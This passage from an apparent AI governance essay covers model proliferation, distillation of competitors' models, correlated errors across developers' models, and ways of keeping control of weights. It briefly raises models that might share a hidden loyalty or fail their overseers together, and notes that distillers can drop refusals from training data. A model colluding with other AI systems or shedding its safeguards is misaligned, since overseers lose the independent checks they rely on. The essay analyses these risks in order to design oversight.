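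Suppose 80 of every 100 would-be attackers run a model through a hosting company and the other 20 run it on their own machines. If the hosts' screening catches 90% of the attackers who use them, 28 of the 100 can still use the model. If half of those caught then switch to their own machines, that number rises to 64. Screening is therefore most effective while running a model privately is expensive or difficult, and it becomes less effective as consumer hardware becomes able to run the model. A host in another country may not screen at all.

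Moonshot has kept a little authority through the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page. A hosting business whose group has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, though internal use is exempt. Moonshot could therefore refuse a large, law-abiding host, but small hosts don't need its consent and criminals can ignore the licence.

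China's government could have a much larger effect on future releases. In July 2026 the Trivium China Podcast discussed a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators were talking to large cloud companies about tighter export controls on AI, possibly including model weights. Most open models near the frontier come from China, so one government could stop most of the supply.

Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that controls based on compute assume large, visible training runs by a few companies, and that small, hidden, decentralized and open-weight models would weaken these controls. These trends reinforce one another because a smaller model is easier to train on scattered machines and easier for users to run privately, which weakens control over both training and hosting. Kembery recommends protecting algorithms and other sensitive information as well,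 but acknowledges that this has limits.

### Learning from a competitor's model

A company can learn from a competitor's model without having its weights. In distillation, the company sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. This is cheap because the stronger model has already found good solutions. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

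Selling access to a closed model can therefore increase the number of organizations that develop advanced AI, even if no one else obtains the weights. The seller can reduce this effect by banning suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or choosing its customers. Competitors had no ordinary way to distil Mythos Preview while Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and said Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations, according to the website Miraflow. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder reports that he also alleged Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under American export controls.

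According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's uneven abilities indirectly support the distillation claim. The model did well on general tests but much worse than American models at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would have collected few examples of that skill.

This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Moonshot may have concentrated on the public benchmarks that attract customers, or hacking may be harder to learn. If a shortage of hacking examples held Kimi K3 back, Moonshot overcame it in just over three months, since K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5. The pattern of scores is weak evidence about what Moonshot did, and the earlier accusation came from Anthropic, a competitor.

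Some American officials responded to the alleged distillation by suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. Restrictions on using the finished models would reduce Moonshot's business in America, but they wouldn't stop it from collecting answers. Any company that sells a model to the public also struggles to tell a distiller from a customer who uses the model heavily.

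Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American companies build training data and sell it to Chinese laboratories. If a supplier's data contain a systematic mistake, competing companies in both countries may train it into their models without copying anything from each other.

Distillation can also combine two developers' faults in one model. *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder*, a community project, trained an open Qwen model on reconstructed reasoning from Claude Opus, and warns that the result has not had a full safety evaluation. Such a model may inherit weaknesses from Qwen and habits from Claude. It may not inherit Claude's restraint, because whoever selects the training answers can leave out the refusals.

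### Different companies, similar mistakes

If models from different developers make different mistakes, one can catch what another misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on three sets of results, covering 349, 71 and 20 models. For the two larger sets, it counted how often each pair of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. If two models guessed independently among the three wrong options of a four-choice question, they would agree a third of the time.

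Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the two models. Models with shared characteristics tended to make more similar errors, and so did more accurate models.

The last result is worrying if the best models are meant to check one another. It may partly reflect mistakes in the tests, since two good models that reject a faulty answer key are both marked wrong. But it also fits Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which capable human programmers failed on the same difficult cases.

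*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) later tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Majority voting improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single model. Combining different models helped more than running one model several times, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

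*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it warns that different company names are weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public text, start from common base models and use the same tests. It recommends measuring how often models fail together, and doing so again after every update. Even a diverse group of models may miss a danger that nobody told it to look for.

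*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. It measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0) and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. These numbers overstate how much the models share a flaw, because some correlation is unavoidable when the future is uncertain. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since their errors would depend only on the outcomes.

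Correlated errors limit how much extra forecasters can improve an average forecast, whatever causes the correlation. If n forecasts have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. When r is 0.5, forecasts from five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and forecasts from fifty are equivalent to just under two.

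Buyers can get more out of a group of models by choosing ones that differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the outputs of 38 models by measuring how well the texts compress together, after controlling for simpler similarities. Two texts that share many patterns take up little more space than one when compressed together. Models with similar outputs by this measure tended to fail together on ten benchmarks, and groups chosen for their differences gave more correct answers by majority vote. An army that wants several independent AI suppliers could use such a test before signing contracts, though models that pass it could still share a hidden loyalty.

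These studies measured ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers and faulty code, not whether models from different companies would deceive their overseers on the same occasion. Their results are still a good reason not to count five companies as five independent safeguards, especially if some distilled the others' models or started from the same weights.

### Open weights with concentrated compute

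Concentrated compute does little to prevent misuse of a downloadable model when that misuse takes little computation. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a very capable model, and five other companies own most of the chips that can run it quickly. A month later, researchers discover that it gives useful help with making a pathogen. The five companies can block such requests within a day, but that stops only people who use their services. Someone with a downloaded copy needs only a few thousand tokens and can generate them on a rented server or a slow machine at home. Concentrated compute would make a hacking campaign with thousands of simultaneous agents much harder to run, because the campaign would need far more chips.

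Suppose a government tells the five companies to cut off its political opponents. The opponents still have the weights, so they can use a model as good as the government's, but on far fewer machines. Moonshot recommends a 64-chip cluster for Kimi K3, and a data centre with 300,000 accelerators could hold about 4,700 of them. If the opponents can afford one cluster, they can analyse documents and defend their own computers, but they can't match a government that assigns AI agents to watch every citizen. They would be better off if they could use a foreign host, or if more companies owned chips and some refused the order.

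This combination therefore has much of the misuse risk of open weights but only part of the protection against concentrated power. As smaller models catch up, they become more useful both to people opposing concentrated power and to anyone who wants to misuse a model at home.

### Closed weights with shared authority

Suppose instead that one company keeps the weights of the same model in a few guarded data centres, and five outside bodies share authority over the model. Three of the five must approve a release, and any one can order a short pause. When researchers discover that the model helps with pathogens, one body can stop it for everybody the same day. Unless someone has stolen the weights, no copy remains in use. Hospitals that depend on the model also lose it, so they need a substitute ready.

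A government that wants to cut off its opponents would have to persuade enough of the outside bodies or bypass them. If all five depend on that government for money or legal protection, they may all give in, which would leave the opponents with no copy to fall back on. Spreading the five bodies across several countries would make this harder, but it might also make governments less willing to accept the arrangement.

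The company must also be unable to ignore the five bodies. A contract may not be enough if the company's engineers can run the model whenever they like. One safeguard would be to encrypt the weights and divide the key among them, so that the data centre can load the model only when three bodies supply their parts. The approvals would have to expire regularly, because a model already in memory can run without the key. Guarding this system is practical at a few data centres but would be very difficult on thousands of privately owned machines, so shared authority over a closed model works best when compute is concentrated.

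The five bodies also need their own ways of judging the model. If they all test it with one company's AI, or with several models distilled from that AI, a fault in the AI could mislead all of them.

The number of development organizations limits how long these controls can work. If the five bodies refuse to release a dangerous ability, an open-weight developer elsewhere may match it in about half a year, or sooner if the company sells access to the model and the developer can train on its answers. To keep the ability scarce for longer, the five bodies would also need authority over the other developers' releases.
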